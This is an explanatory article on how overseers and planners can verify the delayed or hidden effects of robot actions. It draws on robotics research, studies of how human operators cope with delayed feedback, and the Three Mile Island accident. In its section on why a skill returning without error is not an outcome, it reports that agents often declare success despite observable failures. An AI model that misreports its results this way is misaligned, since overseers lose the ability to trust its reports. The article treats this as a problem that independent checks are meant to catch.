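# Verifying the Delayed Outcomes of Actions by Embodied AI Agents

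## What it takes to know that a robot's action worked

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and changes the physical world through a robot or other machinery, or does so in simulation. Examples include robots that tidy kitchens and AI systems that run laboratory instruments. Such an agent often finishes its part of a job well before anyone can tell how the job turned out. Verifying a delayed outcome means finding out later whether the action had its intended effect and what else it changed.

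Suppose an owner asks a home robot to run the dishwasher. The robot presses the start button. The machine fills, heats and drains, and two hours later the dishes are clean. The next week the owner finds water under the cabinet, where a hose connection has been leaking slowly.

Three kinds of evidence help show whether the robot did what the owner wanted. A command signal is evidence that an order was sent, such as the robot's log entry for the button press. An execution signal is evidence that the dishwasher carried out the order, such as the hum of the pump. An outcome signal is evidence that the world changed as intended, and here the only such evidence is the condition of the plates. People also confuse these signals. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant believed a valve had closed because of a light that reflected only the command sent to the valve.

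The water under the cabinet is a side effect, a change the action caused that was not part of the goal. A robot that reports success after finding every plate spotless is right about the plates, but it has not checked the hose.

This story involves two delays. The effect delay is the time between an action and its effect in the world. The reporting delay is the time between that effect and the moment the agent or a responsible person learns of it. For the dishes, the effect delay is two hours and the reporting delay lasts until somebody opens the door. For the leak, the connection may have begun to drip during the first cycle, so that the effect delay was minutes and the reporting delay a week. Or it may have held for six days and then given way, so that the effect delay was six days. The puddle may look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A moisture sensor under the cabinet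 would shorten the reporting delay but not the effect delay. While the water sat unseen, it was hidden feedback, which is an effect that has occurred, or failed to occur, without the available sensors showing it.

The overseer is the person or team responsible for checking what the agent did and stepping in. In a home, this may be the owner or a company's remote staff. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes a cleaning service whose humanoid streams its every move to human operators, who control it from a few miles away. Such operators see what the robot's cameras show, which would include the start button but not the hose.

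People would supervise more autonomous robots less closely. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes levels of autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 2, a person watches the robot constantly. At level 3, the person need not watch but must step in when the robot requests help, and at level 4, the person handles exception tickets. A request or ticket goes out only if some component has detected a problem, so a leak that no component detects would go unreported. The survey found no evidence of sustained, unattended level 4 operation across a broad, validated domain, so a robot that runs a household's dishwasher for months without supervision would go somewhat beyond what has been documented.

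### How a robot agent is put together

Most current designs divide the work by timescale. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common three-part arrangement. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, reads the instruction and the scene. A vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into movement commands, and a controller beneath both carries out the coordinated motion. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 fits at the top of this arrangement. It plans the steps of a task and hands motor execution to whatever vision-language-action model the developer has declared as a tool (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

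The middle layer is optional. Huh and colleagues leave it out and have a general model, GPT Astra, call a library of skills such as navigating, picking, placing and opening a drawer. In other systems, the general model writes a program that calls perception and control functions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls the software around the model the "harness". The harness runs these programs, records what happened and selects what to keep between model calls. For the dishwasher, the plan might consist of three calls: go to the machine, close the door, press start.

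Some component then has to decide that the task is over. Often this is a success detector, a program or model that judges from sensor data whether a task succeeded. *FEIJOA* (2026), a system for mobile robots, for example, uses gripper feedback as evidence that the robot holds an object and the position of the base to determine where a drive ended. For effects that must be checked visually, the skill's code writes a claim, such as that the object is now at its destination, and passes it to a visual judge with images from before and after the attempt. The judge returns success, failure or uncertain, with a written justification.

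The planner and the detector can be the same model. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* documentation lists success detection next to robot orchestration among the abilities of a single model. This is convenient, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multimodal Embodied Agents* that an actor and a checker that share sensors, models or training data can make the same mistakes. If the camera image doesn't show that the door is ajar, asking a second question about the same image will not help much.

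### Why "the skill returned without error" is not an outcome

When a skill returns normally, its code has run to the end. For a button-pressing skill, this might mean that the fingertip reached the planned position and met some resistance. The skill would return the same value even if the appliance's child lock were on or its water tap were shut.

Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, gives the example of a robot that must carry a book to a sofa, which requires that it first be holding the book. A command to close the gripper does not establish this, because the gripper may have closed without grasping the book. If the planner treats the command as proof, every later step depends on a condition that was never met, and the robot may walk to the sofa without the book. Quartey's remedy is to train skills that produce, along with their movements, a running estimate of conditions such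 as "the robot holds the book". These estimates are much more useful to a planner than "no error", but Quartey notes that they are predictions and do not measure success independently.

Knowing whether an action worked is difficult partly because the movement layer's output doesn't include that judgment. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes policies in this layer as taking the last few observations and the current subgoal as input and producing a short sequence of future actions. The survey therefore recommends that the execution layer return observations and a status, including failure and partial completion, not just confirmation that a command was sent. Chen and colleagues likewise have execution report progress, termination status and faults, while a separate verification step compares evidence gathered after the action with the task's criteria.

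Even a skill that did achieve its own effect may leave the task undone. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) writes the test for a whole run $\rho$ of a task $\tau$ as

$$S(\rho;\tau) = \mathbb{I}[G(\rho) \wedge C(\rho)],$$

which equals 1 if the run meets the goal $G$ and also respects the constraints $C$, and 0 otherwise. Pressing start correctly satisfies neither on its own. The formula also shows where side effects come in, or fail to. They count only through $C$, and somebody has to write $C$ down in advance. A constraint such as "break no plates" is easy to think of. "Leave the floor under the cabinet dry for the next week" is not, and without it the formula returns 1 while the hose drips.

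An agent that has observed a state must still verify that it is the one the person wanted. In *Voice Agents*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separate choosing a tool from running it, running it from changing the world, and observing the world from verifying that the user's goal was met. For example, a dishwasher's display can correctly read "end" after a full cycle even though a blocked spray arm has left the dishes dirty. The agent's own report isn't enough to verify the goal either. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *RUIBench* that agents often declare success despite observable failures. When scoring humanoid robots, *HODAgent* (2026) sensibly gives simulator-grounded outcomes precedence over whatever the agent reports.

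### Four situations a checker can face

An action's effect can be immediate or delayed, and the available sensors may or may not detect it. These properties vary independently, and a checker needs different things in each of the four combinations.

Some outcomes are **immediate and visible**. When a robot sets a cup on a shelf, the result is in front of the camera as soon as the gripper opens. The checker needs images from before and after, and a definite criterion for success, such as the cup standing upright and staying put once the hand withdraws. People rarely spell out such criteria. Li and colleagues note that a physical instruction usually leaves open how far a drawer must open or where an object must end up. Much of the checking that robot agents do today is of this kind. For example, the verification skill in *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026) compares evidence from before and after an action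 and checks only the immediate physical outcome. A check like this could correctly confirm that the dishwasher started, but not that the plates came out clean.

Some outcomes are immediate but hidden. When a robot pushes a plug into a socket behind a cabinet, the contacts meet or fail to meet right away, but the camera shows only the back of the robot's hand. Waiting doesn't help, so the checker needs other evidence, such as a force reading, a different viewpoint, or a lamp that lights when the robot flips the switch. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* points out that a better viewpoint cannot reveal a closed interior, so the robot may have to probe by touching or moving things, which risks disturbing the scene irreversibly or doing harm.

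Recording what remains unseen also helps. In *CHASE* (2026), where robots acquire skills by exploring, each skill call returns separate physical and information results. If the robot opens a drawer but something still blocks its view of the inside, the system counts the opening as done and leaves the question about the contents unresolved. Conversely, a failed grasp can still give the robot good evidence of where the object is.

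**Late and visible.** A robot sets an oven with a temperature display to 200 degrees. Five seconds later, the display still shows a cold oven, whether or not the heating element works. The sensor is fine, but the check came too early. The checker has to keep track of the outcome it is waiting for, check again at a suitable time, and mark the outcome as pending, rather than as a success or failure, until it can be judged.

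Software agents have the same problem. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success as a condition on the state of the world after the agent has sent its request, and notes that a verifier can return a false negative when the change takes time to become visible. This can be worse for robots, because the natural response to an apparent failure is to try again, and repeating a physical action can undo it. On some dishwashers, for example, pressing the start button a second time cancels the cycle.

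Some outcomes are both delayed and hidden. Suppose a laboratory robot places a sealed, opaque tube in an incubator, where a culture should grow overnight. Neither waiting overnight nor filming the tube will show whether the culture has grown. Someone has to decide beforehand when to check and with what instrument, because opening the tube too early may spoil the sample. The checker also needs a record of which tube the robot handled, what the robot did, and what state the sample was in at the start. Without that record, it is hard to connect the next morning's result to the robot's action.

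Finding the cause of a failure is a further problem. Chen and colleagues observe that an object outside its target area proves that a condition was not met, but does not show whether the robot misidentified something, planned badly or moved badly. Their example concerns a placement the robot has just attempted. A night's delay would probably make the cause harder to find, because anything else that happened in the laboratory could also be responsible.

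A single action can have effects in several of these categories. The dishwasher's start lamp lights immediately and in plain view. The clean dishes come later and stay hidden until somebody opens the door. The leak is hidden and may also be delayed. Overseers can make a hidden effect visible by putting a sensor in the right spot, but they can do much less about delay, since a two-hour cycle takes two hours however closely they monitor it.

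### Who can know what, when, and at what cost

For any action of this kind, the practical question is who can know what, when, and with how much effort or expense. The robot knows at once that it pressed the dishwasher's button. Within a minute or so, a microphone or camera can pick up signs that the machine is running. After two hours, either the robot has to make a trip back to open the door or the owner has to take a moment to do it. To learn of the leak early, the owner needs a sensor under the cabinet, and without one may have to pay for a new floor.

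The usefulness of a verdict on an action depends heavily on when it arrives. Chen and colleagues treat timeliness as part of a verdict's correctness, requiring it to arrive while the robot can still change the outcome by continuing, replanning, asking for help or stopping. When the effect is slow, this requirement makes accuracy harder to achieve. One minute into a dishwasher cycle, the robot still has time to intervene but can tell very little about how the plates will turn out. It can be nearly certain after two hours, but by then all it can do is run another wash.

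Current tests understate how hard it is for a robot to know whether its action worked, for two reasons. First, tests in simulation can check the outcome directly from the simulator's state. Li and colleagues point out that these checks may use quantities the robot could not observe, and a real kitchen has no simulator state to check. Second, benchmarks tend to rely on an external evaluator to judge success. Of the 64 benchmarks for computer-using and robotic agents that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only three explicitly assess whether the agent itself can tell success from failure, and one of those three concerns software tasks.

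The other reason is that tests are short. Robot researchers usually count in episodes, which Li and colleagues define as one execution from an initial state until the program terminates or reaches a limit. They say that evaluating a program that drives a robot directly typically takes one episode, lasting seconds to minutes. An episode that stops at the button press ends before the dishes are clean or a leak appears. Evidence about checking at that timescale can suggest what might work over hours or weeks, but this is an inference, and it is most likely to fail for hidden effects.

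## How human operators cope with late and hidden feedback

Since the 1960s, researchers have measured how well people control slow and distant equipment. In a typical experiment, someone controls a simulated system that responds late, and the researchers compare their performance with that of an ideal controller or of people who face no delay. The delays range from a few seconds to several simulated years. Participants nearly always see the result eventually, so accidents are a better source on what happens when people don't. The accident at Three Mile Island is unusually well documented.

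### Moving, then waiting

When an engineer on Earth operates a mechanical arm on the Moon, a signal relayed by satellite takes five to six seconds for the round trip (Black, 1970, *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*). The engineer therefore sees each movement five to six seconds after commanding it. An engineer who keeps moving the arm during the delay will try to correct errors that an earlier movement has already corrected, and so overshoot.

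William Ferrell, who studied delayed feedback with Thomas Sheridan at MIT in the 1960s, found that operators could still do the work, but slowly. Some engineers had supposed that such a delay would make it impossible. His operators used a simple manipulator that could move in two directions and grasp. They used a strategy called "move and wait": they made a movement without feedback, stopped until the delayed picture showed the result, and then made the next one.

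They did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take. He needed to know the delay, the time the task took without a delay, and the number of separate moves it required. In its simplest form, which leaves out the operator's reaction time after each wait, the relation is

$$T_D \approx T_0 + N D,$$

where $T_D$ is the completion time with the delay, $T_0$ the completion time without it, $N$ the number of waits and $D$ the length of the delay. To take invented numbers, suppose that stacking two blocks takes 20 seconds without a delay and requires eight waits. With a delay of 3.5 seconds, the formula predicts 20 + 8 × 3.5 = 48 seconds, of which the operator spends 28 waiting for the picture.

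Black tested whether this held for a more capable arm, which had six degrees of freedom and followed the motions of the operator's own arm and hand. To produce the delay, he ran videotape at 7.5 inches per second from a recorder to a player whose head was 26.25 inches further along, so the operator saw everything 3.5 seconds late. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate over a peg, each at an easier and a harder scale. Black turned off the arm's force feedback and played white noise into the operators' earphones, because they might otherwise have heard a block fall before they saw it.

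Completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay most affected the parts of the task that needed the greatest precision, and final positioning took up a larger share of the total time. This makes sense because carrying a half-inch peg across the table takes one or two large movements, while getting it into a hole an eighth of an inch wider takes several small corrections, each requiring a wait. The study had only three participants, but its result agrees with Ferrell's.

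None of these studies tested the strategy with delays of hours. If the formula held for such delays, a job with eight waits and an effect delay of two hours would take at least sixteen hours. An operator usually can't shorten the delay, so they can reduce the total waiting time only by waiting fewer times.

McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested supervisory control, in which a person calls automatic routines and leaves the detailed movements to them. Participants guided a pair of fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and place it in a hole. They could hand over to three routines, which grasped and lifted the block, searched for the hole, and lowered and released the block. The routines used simulated touch, load and velocity sensors at the remote site, where there was no transmission delay. They could therefore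 detect that the block was resting on the ground without the operator having to wait for a picture of it.

The routines helped less than one might hope, easing the operators' perceptual load more than they cut completion time, and operators needed more training to use them. McCandlish also reports anecdotally that operators tended to want to see the scene while a routine ran, to stay confident that it was doing what they had intended. The view apparently didn't have to be continuous, since intermittent pictures did not seem to impair performance in related runs under direct control. McCandlish suggested that several operators might share one video channel.

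### Delays that people see and delays they have to infer

Black's operators faced a constant delay of a few seconds and knew its cause. Someone waiting for a result often knows neither how long the delay will last nor what is causing it. In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg distinguish three kinds of delay. Dead time is the interval between a decision and the start of the system's response. A time constant is the time the response needs to take effect. An information delay is the interval between the effect and the decision maker learning of it. The first two are parts of the effect delay, and the third is a reporting delay. Brehmer and Elg point out that all three look alike to the person waiting, who has made a decision and heard nothing so far.

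Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, studied these delays with a simulated forest fire. The participant plays a fire chief who sees the fire on a map, sends out firefighting units and receives their reports. The fire spreads while the units travel, so the chief has to send enough to fight the fire as it will be when they arrive.

In 1989, Brehmer found that participants coped with travel and spreading times by learning to respond quickly and with many units, but had considerable trouble with dead time and delayed reports. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that this is because people can see the effects of time constants, such as a unit moving across the map, but have to infer dead time and reporting delays. A late report looks just like a current one, so a chief who reads that a unit is still fighting a fire may not realize that it finished some time ago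 and could be somewhere else.

Later experiments cast doubt on how well people understand even the delays they can see. Brehmer and Nählinder had ten students each fight 28 fires with eight units on a map of 18 by 18 squares. One unit sent directly to a nearby fire could put it out, while a distant fire required four. The students sent more units to distant fires, an average of 4.2, but they still sent 3.2 to nearby ones, about three times as many as needed. They also lost 5.7 squares to each distant fire, when correct commands to units waiting at the base would have held the loss to four.

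Before the fires started, the students issued about 15 commands per game, enough to move nearly all of their units to new positions. Brehmer and Nählinder interpret this as a way to avoid learning the timing, since a chief with units spread over the map can treat every fire in roughly the same way. When participants in a second experiment could not move their units in advance, their performance fell and they no longer distinguished between the two kinds of fire.

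Brehmer and Elg then gave 46 students 60 practice fires and showed them the correct deployment after every mistake. The students still did not learn the time constants. They tended to send more than the minimum, a heuristic that Brehmer and Elg call "better safe than sorry".

These heuristics can be sensible. Real fire services use the first one, and many American cities require fire stations to be close enough to reach any burning house within a set number of minutes. Oversized responses also work well when the excess does little harm, as with an extra fire engine, but they work badly when it causes a new problem, as with too much heat in an oven or too large a dose of medicine.

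### Forgetting what is already on its way

One reason people send too much is that they don't count what they have already sent. Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, measured how common this is. His 49 participants included MIT students, professional economists and several company presidents. Each managed the part of a simulated economy that makes machinery and other capital goods. In each of 36 simulated two-year periods, the participant decided how much new production capacity to order, and the orders arrived after a delay. In the third period, demand from the rest of the economy rose from 450 to 500 units and stayed there. The score was the average gap between desired production and capacity, so lower was better.

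An ideal player would have scored 19 and settled the system five periods after the change. The participants averaged 591, or 432 without one disastrous game, and the best player scored 78. In a typical game, the player saw unfilled orders pile up, ordered more and more capacity, and ended up with over 1,600 units, up from 500. Only four of the 49 participants brought the system back to equilibrium before the game ended.

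The screen showed players the whole state of the system at all times, including what they had ordered but not yet received, which Sterman calls the supply line. The only thing they couldn't know was future demand.

Sterman fitted a simple rule to each player's decisions:

$$O = \max\bigl(0,\; L + \alpha_K (K^* - K) + \alpha_S (S^* - S)\bigr)$$

Here $O$ is the order, $L$ the capacity lost to wear, $K$ the present capacity and $K^*$ the desired one. $S$ is the supply line and $S^*$ the supply line needed to keep replacing what wears out. The number $\alpha_K$ measures how aggressively the player tries to close the capacity gap, and $\alpha_S$ measures how much the player allows for what is already on order.

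An example shows why $\alpha_S$ matters. Suppose a player needs 100 more units, deliveries take three periods, $\alpha_K$ is 0.5 and nothing wears out. If $\alpha_S$ is zero, the player orders 50 units in each of the first three periods, because the gap is still 100 each time. Those orders total 150 units, 50 more than the player needs. If $\alpha_S$ is also 0.5, the player orders 50, then 25, then 12.5.

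In 27 of the 49 games, Sterman's estimate of $\alpha_S$ was zero or statistically indistinguishable from it. Players who allowed less for the supply line, or who tried to close the gap more aggressively, had significantly worse scores. Move and wait protects an operator against this error because the operator doesn't send a second command until the result of the first is in. Sterman's players could not simply have used this strategy, since demand would have continued to go unmet while they waited.

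The players' second mistake, which had little to do with memory, was to overlook how their own orders affected demand. It takes machinery to make machinery, so each order for new capacity added to the demand that the player was trying to meet. Many players were confused to find that ordering more seemed to make the shortage worse. To see what would have happened without this effect, Sterman ran the fitted rule, with average values for $\alpha_K$ and $\alpha_S$, for a single firm too small to influence demand or delivery times. The system settled quickly without oscillating, whereas the same rule produced large swings in the full economy. The rule was reasonable if orders did not affect demand or delivery times, as the players assumed. Sterman connects this with earlier experiments, including one by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which people reasoned along single chains of cause and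 effect and had difficulty with side effects.

Dörner also helped develop a simpler test, in which participants control the temperature of a cold-storage room by hand and each adjustment takes effect after a delay. In the original study, about one participant in five coped adequately. *Cultural differences in dynamic decision-making strategies in a non-linear, time-delayed task* (2011) reports a similar proportion across Germany, the United States, India, the Philippines and Brazil. Participants who adapted cautiously did best, and those who swung the control from one extreme to the other did worst, perhaps because they were reacting to a temperature that did not yet reflect their last adjustment.

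### What practice and explanation change

In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez present evidence that people can handle delays, and they attribute roughly the opposite view to Sterman. They used the "beer game", in which a player runs one link of a supply chain. Their 20 participants ordered beer from a factory that received each order a week later and needed two more weeks to deliver. Players paid for unsold stock and paid twice as much per case for orders they couldn't fill. The usual experiment lasts one simulated year, but Fu and Gonzalez had everyone play twenty, and shifted the weeks in which demand changed so that players could not memorize them.

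The average cost fell from $372 in the first game to $153 in the eleventh and $91 in the twentieth, the last. Half of the players thought aloud in those three games, which gives some idea of what they learned. In the first game, they mentioned the supply line about an eighth as often as their current stock and backlog. By the twentieth, they mentioned it slightly more often. They also talked much more about what would happen next.

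The players could get this practice in a laboratory only because the delays were simulated. With real three-week deliveries, it would have taken twenty years. Sterman notes that inexperienced drinkers often drink too much because alcohol takes time to act, but they tend to learn because they feel the effect that evening and the hangover the next morning. In business, he notes, learning may take longer than a manager stays in the job.

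Some evidence also suggests that longer delays don't always worsen performance. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), MIT students adjusted production to meet varying sales over 30 steps. Part of the sales depended on the student's own production, with a delay of zero, two or four steps. The strength of this dependence affected performance, but the length of the delay had no detectable effect.

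I would be a mistake to lean on this result heavily, for several reasons.

Only nine students finished the experiment. Diehl told them the length and strength of the dependence before each game, whereas people outside a laboratory usually have to work these out. The delay applied to a secondary consequence of the decision, while the production itself reached the inventory as usual. Diehl scored each game against the best possible result under the same conditions, so the scores leave out any costs that a delay would add even for an ideal controller.

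*Training under Imposed Communication Delays Benefits Performance Effectiveness of Distributed Teams* (Dove-Steinkamp and Henning, 2012) found that long delays can be useful in training. Pairs of students fought a simulated fire while talking over a link that delayed their speech by two to six seconds. Pairs who practised with a steady two-second delay remained mediocre. Those who practised with four or six seconds improved more and also did better in a final trial with a four-second delay. Perhaps the longer delays forced pairs to plan what they said, while the two-second delay was easy to ignore.

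The kind of feedback people get also matters. In a 1993 experiment, participants managed simulated software projects with one of three kinds of help. Outcome feedback gives people the results of their earlier decisions. Cognitive feedback explains how the parts of the system are related and how the effects of decisions spread through it. Feedforward gives guidance before the decision. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* reports that participants performed best with cognitive feedback, second best with feedforward, and poorly with outcome feedback.

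A second experiment by Fu and Gonzalez supports the same conclusion. They removed everything from the screen that a player did not need for the next order, such as other companies' stocks and costs. In the first game, these players' costs averaged $218, compared with $372 for players with the full display. By the twentieth game the two groups were about equal, so the simpler screen mainly saved people time learning which information mattered. Simpler displays might help people who supervise robots in the same way, but neither experiment involved an outcome that the screen did not show.

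### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed, and a few seconds later the reactor shut itself down. The pressure then dropped, and the valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

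The operators trusted a light that showed only that the electric power used to open the valve was off, not whether the valve had closed. Cooling water kept escaping for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity, through the valve and a drain line that the operators had opened.

Other instruments disagreed with the light from early on:

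| Evidence | What caused it | What the operators made of it |
|---|---|---|
| The drain pipe below the valve was hot, at up to 285°F | Steam was flowing through the open valve | They put it down to leftover heat and a known small leak |
| Pressure fell while the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, rose | Water was boiling in the reactor, and the steam pushed water into the tank | They thought there was too much water and cut emergency injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100 |
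| At 4:11, an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building | The escaping water had overflowed its tank | They did not know where the water came from, and later stopped the sump pumps |
| At 4:20, neutron readings were above normal | Steam bubbles had formed in the core | They did not recognize the significance |
| Shortly after 5:00, the main cooling pumps shook violently | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | They feared damage to the pumps and shut them down |

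The hot pipe is the most instructive of these because the plant had a written rule for it. One emergency procedure stated that a reading of 200°F indicated an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and William Zewe, the shift supervisor, later testified that he had seen readings of about 198°F in the logs and could remember some just over 200°F. With ordinary readings so close to the threshold, the rule was of little use. Zewe also reasoned that the valve had just opened, so the pipe would be hot and would need some time to cool. That explanation was good at 4:05 but should have been much less convincing by 5:00, and checking the pipe temperature again at a fixed time might have shown that it was wrong.

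The rising water level misled the operators in another way. They had learned in training to keep the system from filling completely, because pressure is then hard to control, and they judged the amount of water in the whole system by the level in the tank, which was normally a good measure. George Kunder, a plant superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, said he had never before seen the level so high and the pressure low at the same time. The training simulator could not reproduce the conditions of the accident.

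The operators also faced reporting delays. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

At 6:22 the operators closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. Accounts differ on why they did it. In a conference call shortly after 6:00, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked whether the backup valve was shut. One operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but at another time said the crew could think of nothing else to try. In the first two accounts, the idea came from someone who had not spent two hours working from the original explanation.

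By then the top of the core was out of the water, and almost another hour passed before the operators restored the emergency injection. Investigators later estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. They also concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the injection pumps running. Most of the harm therefore came from what the operators did because they believed the valve was closed.

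A similar valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, in September 1977. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other utilities what operators should do in such a case, and the people who needed to know the outcome did not hear of it for a year and a half.

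After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room, an aim that the NRC's *Task II.D* describes as "positive indication" of valve position. EPRI, the US electric power industry's research institute, evaluated acoustic sensors, which work like microphones on the outside of the valve or a nearby pipe. Steam flowing through an open valve is much louder than the background noise when the valve is tightly shut. Some plants instead used pressure switches in the discharge pipe, and at least one later installed sensors that measure displacement at the valve itself.

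A displacement sensor gives an execution signal because it detects whether the valve moved. A microphone comes closer to an outcome signal because it picks up the sound of flowing steam, and the operators' goal is to stop that flow. Both sensors can miss a small leak if the valve reaches its closed position but still lets out steam too quietly for the microphone to pick up.

Better evidence also costs money. The BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) asked the regulator to relax the requirement for boiling water reactors, a different design from the one at Three Mile Island. Many plants had paid to repair unreliable acoustic monitors, and one had spent more than $2.5 million on a replacement system. The owners argued that a stuck valve is a mild event in their reactors, that operators can detect it from pressure and water temperature,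 and that no emergency decision depends on knowing the valve's position. The owners had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the principle behind it is sound. A sensor is worth its cost if operators would act differently because of what it shows. Knowing that the valve was open would have changed what operators did at Three Mile Island, where it was draining the water that cooled the core.

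### What carries over to robots

A robot has some advantages over these operators. It doesn't get tired or bored, so it can follow the move-and-wait strategy for hours, provided its software has sensible rules for what to do while waiting. It can read every sensor once a second. It also need not forget pending orders, because a program can record each one and when it was placed.

However, an agent must also use its record of pending orders when it chooses its next action. Sterman's players could see their supply line throughout the game, yet most of them ordered as if it were empty. A robot can make the same mistake if its log lists a pending order but its planner picks the next action from the latest camera image. Such a robot sees a cold oven, turns up the heat, sees that the oven is still cold and turns it up further. In Sterman's terms, its $\alpha_S$ is zero, however good its memory.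 Movement policies that receive only the last few observations and a subgoal have the same problem unless another component tracks pending effects.

A robot can also have the same wrong model of a system as a human operator. Suppose it knows that the oven takes fifteen minutes to heat up but not that opening the door lets heat out. It opens the door to check, finds the oven too cool, and decides to check more often, which slows the heating further. This is the second mistake Sterman's players made, overlooking how their own decisions affected the system, and a record of past commands would not prevent it.

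The Three Mile Island accident suggests that extra sensors would help a robot less than expected if it can explain their readings away. The operators had at least five pieces of evidence that the valve was open despite the indicator light, but they found harmless explanations for some and missed the meaning of the rest. An AI model that has concluded that a valve is closed might likewise dismiss a hot pipe, particularly if its records show that the pipe is usually hot. Studies of human operators can't show whether current models do this more or less readily than people.

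Long delays are likely to hurt robots most in their learning, although this too is an inference. The beer game players improved because they could see the results of a simulated year in one sitting. A robot that waits a week for each result will learn slowly on its own. Its developers can pool results from many robots, or let it practise in a simulator where a week passes in seconds. But a simulator contains only the delays and failures its designers thought to include, and the simulator used to train the operators at Three Mile Island did not include the accident that happened there.

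## Stating the effect, the deadline and the evidence before acting

Before a robot acts, an overseer or the robot's planner can write a success criterion, which is an observable condition, with a deadline, that counts as the intended effect. The explanation that a pipe was still cooling helped mislead the operators at Three Mile Island, and such an explanation is hard to refute unless somebody has decided beforehand how long the cooling should take.

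A request like "run the dishwasher" leaves nearly all of this open. To turn it into a criterion, someone has to write down four things:

1. The effect, described so that a person or a sensor could observe it. "Clean" might mean that no plate shows food on either side.
2. The earliest and latest times at which the effect should show. If the cycle takes 120 minutes, looking inside after 60 is pointless, and a deadline of 150 minutes leaves some slack for cold water.
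3. The conditions that must hold in the meantime. The door has to stay shut, and the water and power have to stay on.
4. The readings that would prove or refute the effect. A camera view of both sides of every plate could do either. The word "end" on the display could not prove it, since it shows only that the cycle has finished.

Stating the criteria before acting matters partly because some evidence can't be collected later. A robot cannot photograph dirty plates once it has washed them. Criteria set in advance are also harder to change to fit the result, for example by deciding that a greasy pan never counted. They can save time too. If someone opens the dishwasher door at minute 40 and leaves it open, the robot need not wait until the deadline at minute 150 to learn that something has gone wrong.

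### How a planner can represent a slow effect

Many planners cannot represent a delay. PDDL has been the standard language for describing actions to planning software for decades, and its classical form treats every action as instantaneous. If an engineer lists "the water has boiled" as an effect of switching on a kettle, the planner may have the robot make tea with cold water a moment later. If the engineer leaves that effect out, no plan leads to boiled water. Of the later versions, PDDL 2.1 allows actions that take time, and PDDL+ adds processes that run on their own. But planners that use these languages generally need a person to supply the full description, including the delays.

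*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) learns such descriptions from a few examples. It distinguishes processes that the robot performs, such as turning on a faucet, from processes that run by themselves once the conditions are right, such as a jug filling under the faucet. The robot often starts the second kind of process, but the process then continues without further action from the robot.

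The system describes each process $L$ by six components:

$$L = \langle \mathrm{PAR},\, C,\, O,\, E,\, W,\, p^{\mathrm{delay}} \rangle$$

$\mathrm{PAR}$ lists the kinds of object involved. For filling a jug, these are a faucet and a jug. The other components in one of the learned models are as follows.

- $C$ is the condition at the start: the faucet is on and the jug is under it. The process begins at the moment this becomes true.
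- $O$ is the condition that must persist until the effect arrives. Here it is the same as $C$, so if the robot removes the jug early, the model predicts no full jug.
- $E$ is the effect, a list of facts that become true or false. Here there is only one, that the jug is full.
- $p^{\mathrm{delay}}$ is a probability distribution over the time between start and effect. For the jug, its mean is 33.1 simulation steps and its standard deviation 6.8.
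- $W$ is the strength, which expresses how likely the effect is when all the conditions have held.

The strength competes with a general tendency of facts to stay as they are, which the model expresses as another learned number, $W_F$. When the effect falls due and no other process bears on the same fact, the model's formula for a fact that is still false reduces to

$$P(\text{the fact becomes true}) = \frac{e^{W}}{e^{W} + e^{W_F}}.$$

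In a made-up example where $W_F$ is 3, a process of strength 3 succeeds half the time and one of strength 6 succeeds about 95% of the time. The model can therefore represent a faucet that usually fills the jug but sometimes doesn't.

Planning is simpler. As Liang and colleagues describe it, the planner's simulation samples a delay when a process starts, schedules the effect, and applies it at the scheduled time if $O$ has held throughout. The simulation does not use the strength, so the resulting plans assume that effects occur, and the robot still has to check whether they did.

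The description also doesn't represent partial progress. If the robot lifts the jug away halfway through and then puts it back, the full delay starts again, although a real half-full jug would need less time.

Even so, the delay distribution gives the earliest and latest times that a success criterion needs. With the numbers above, about 98% of successful fills would finish between step 17 and step 49. Checking before step 17 would almost never find a full jug, and a deadline at step 49 would wrongly count about 1% of successful fills as failures. An overseer who wants fewer false alarms can set a later deadline, but will then learn about real failures later.

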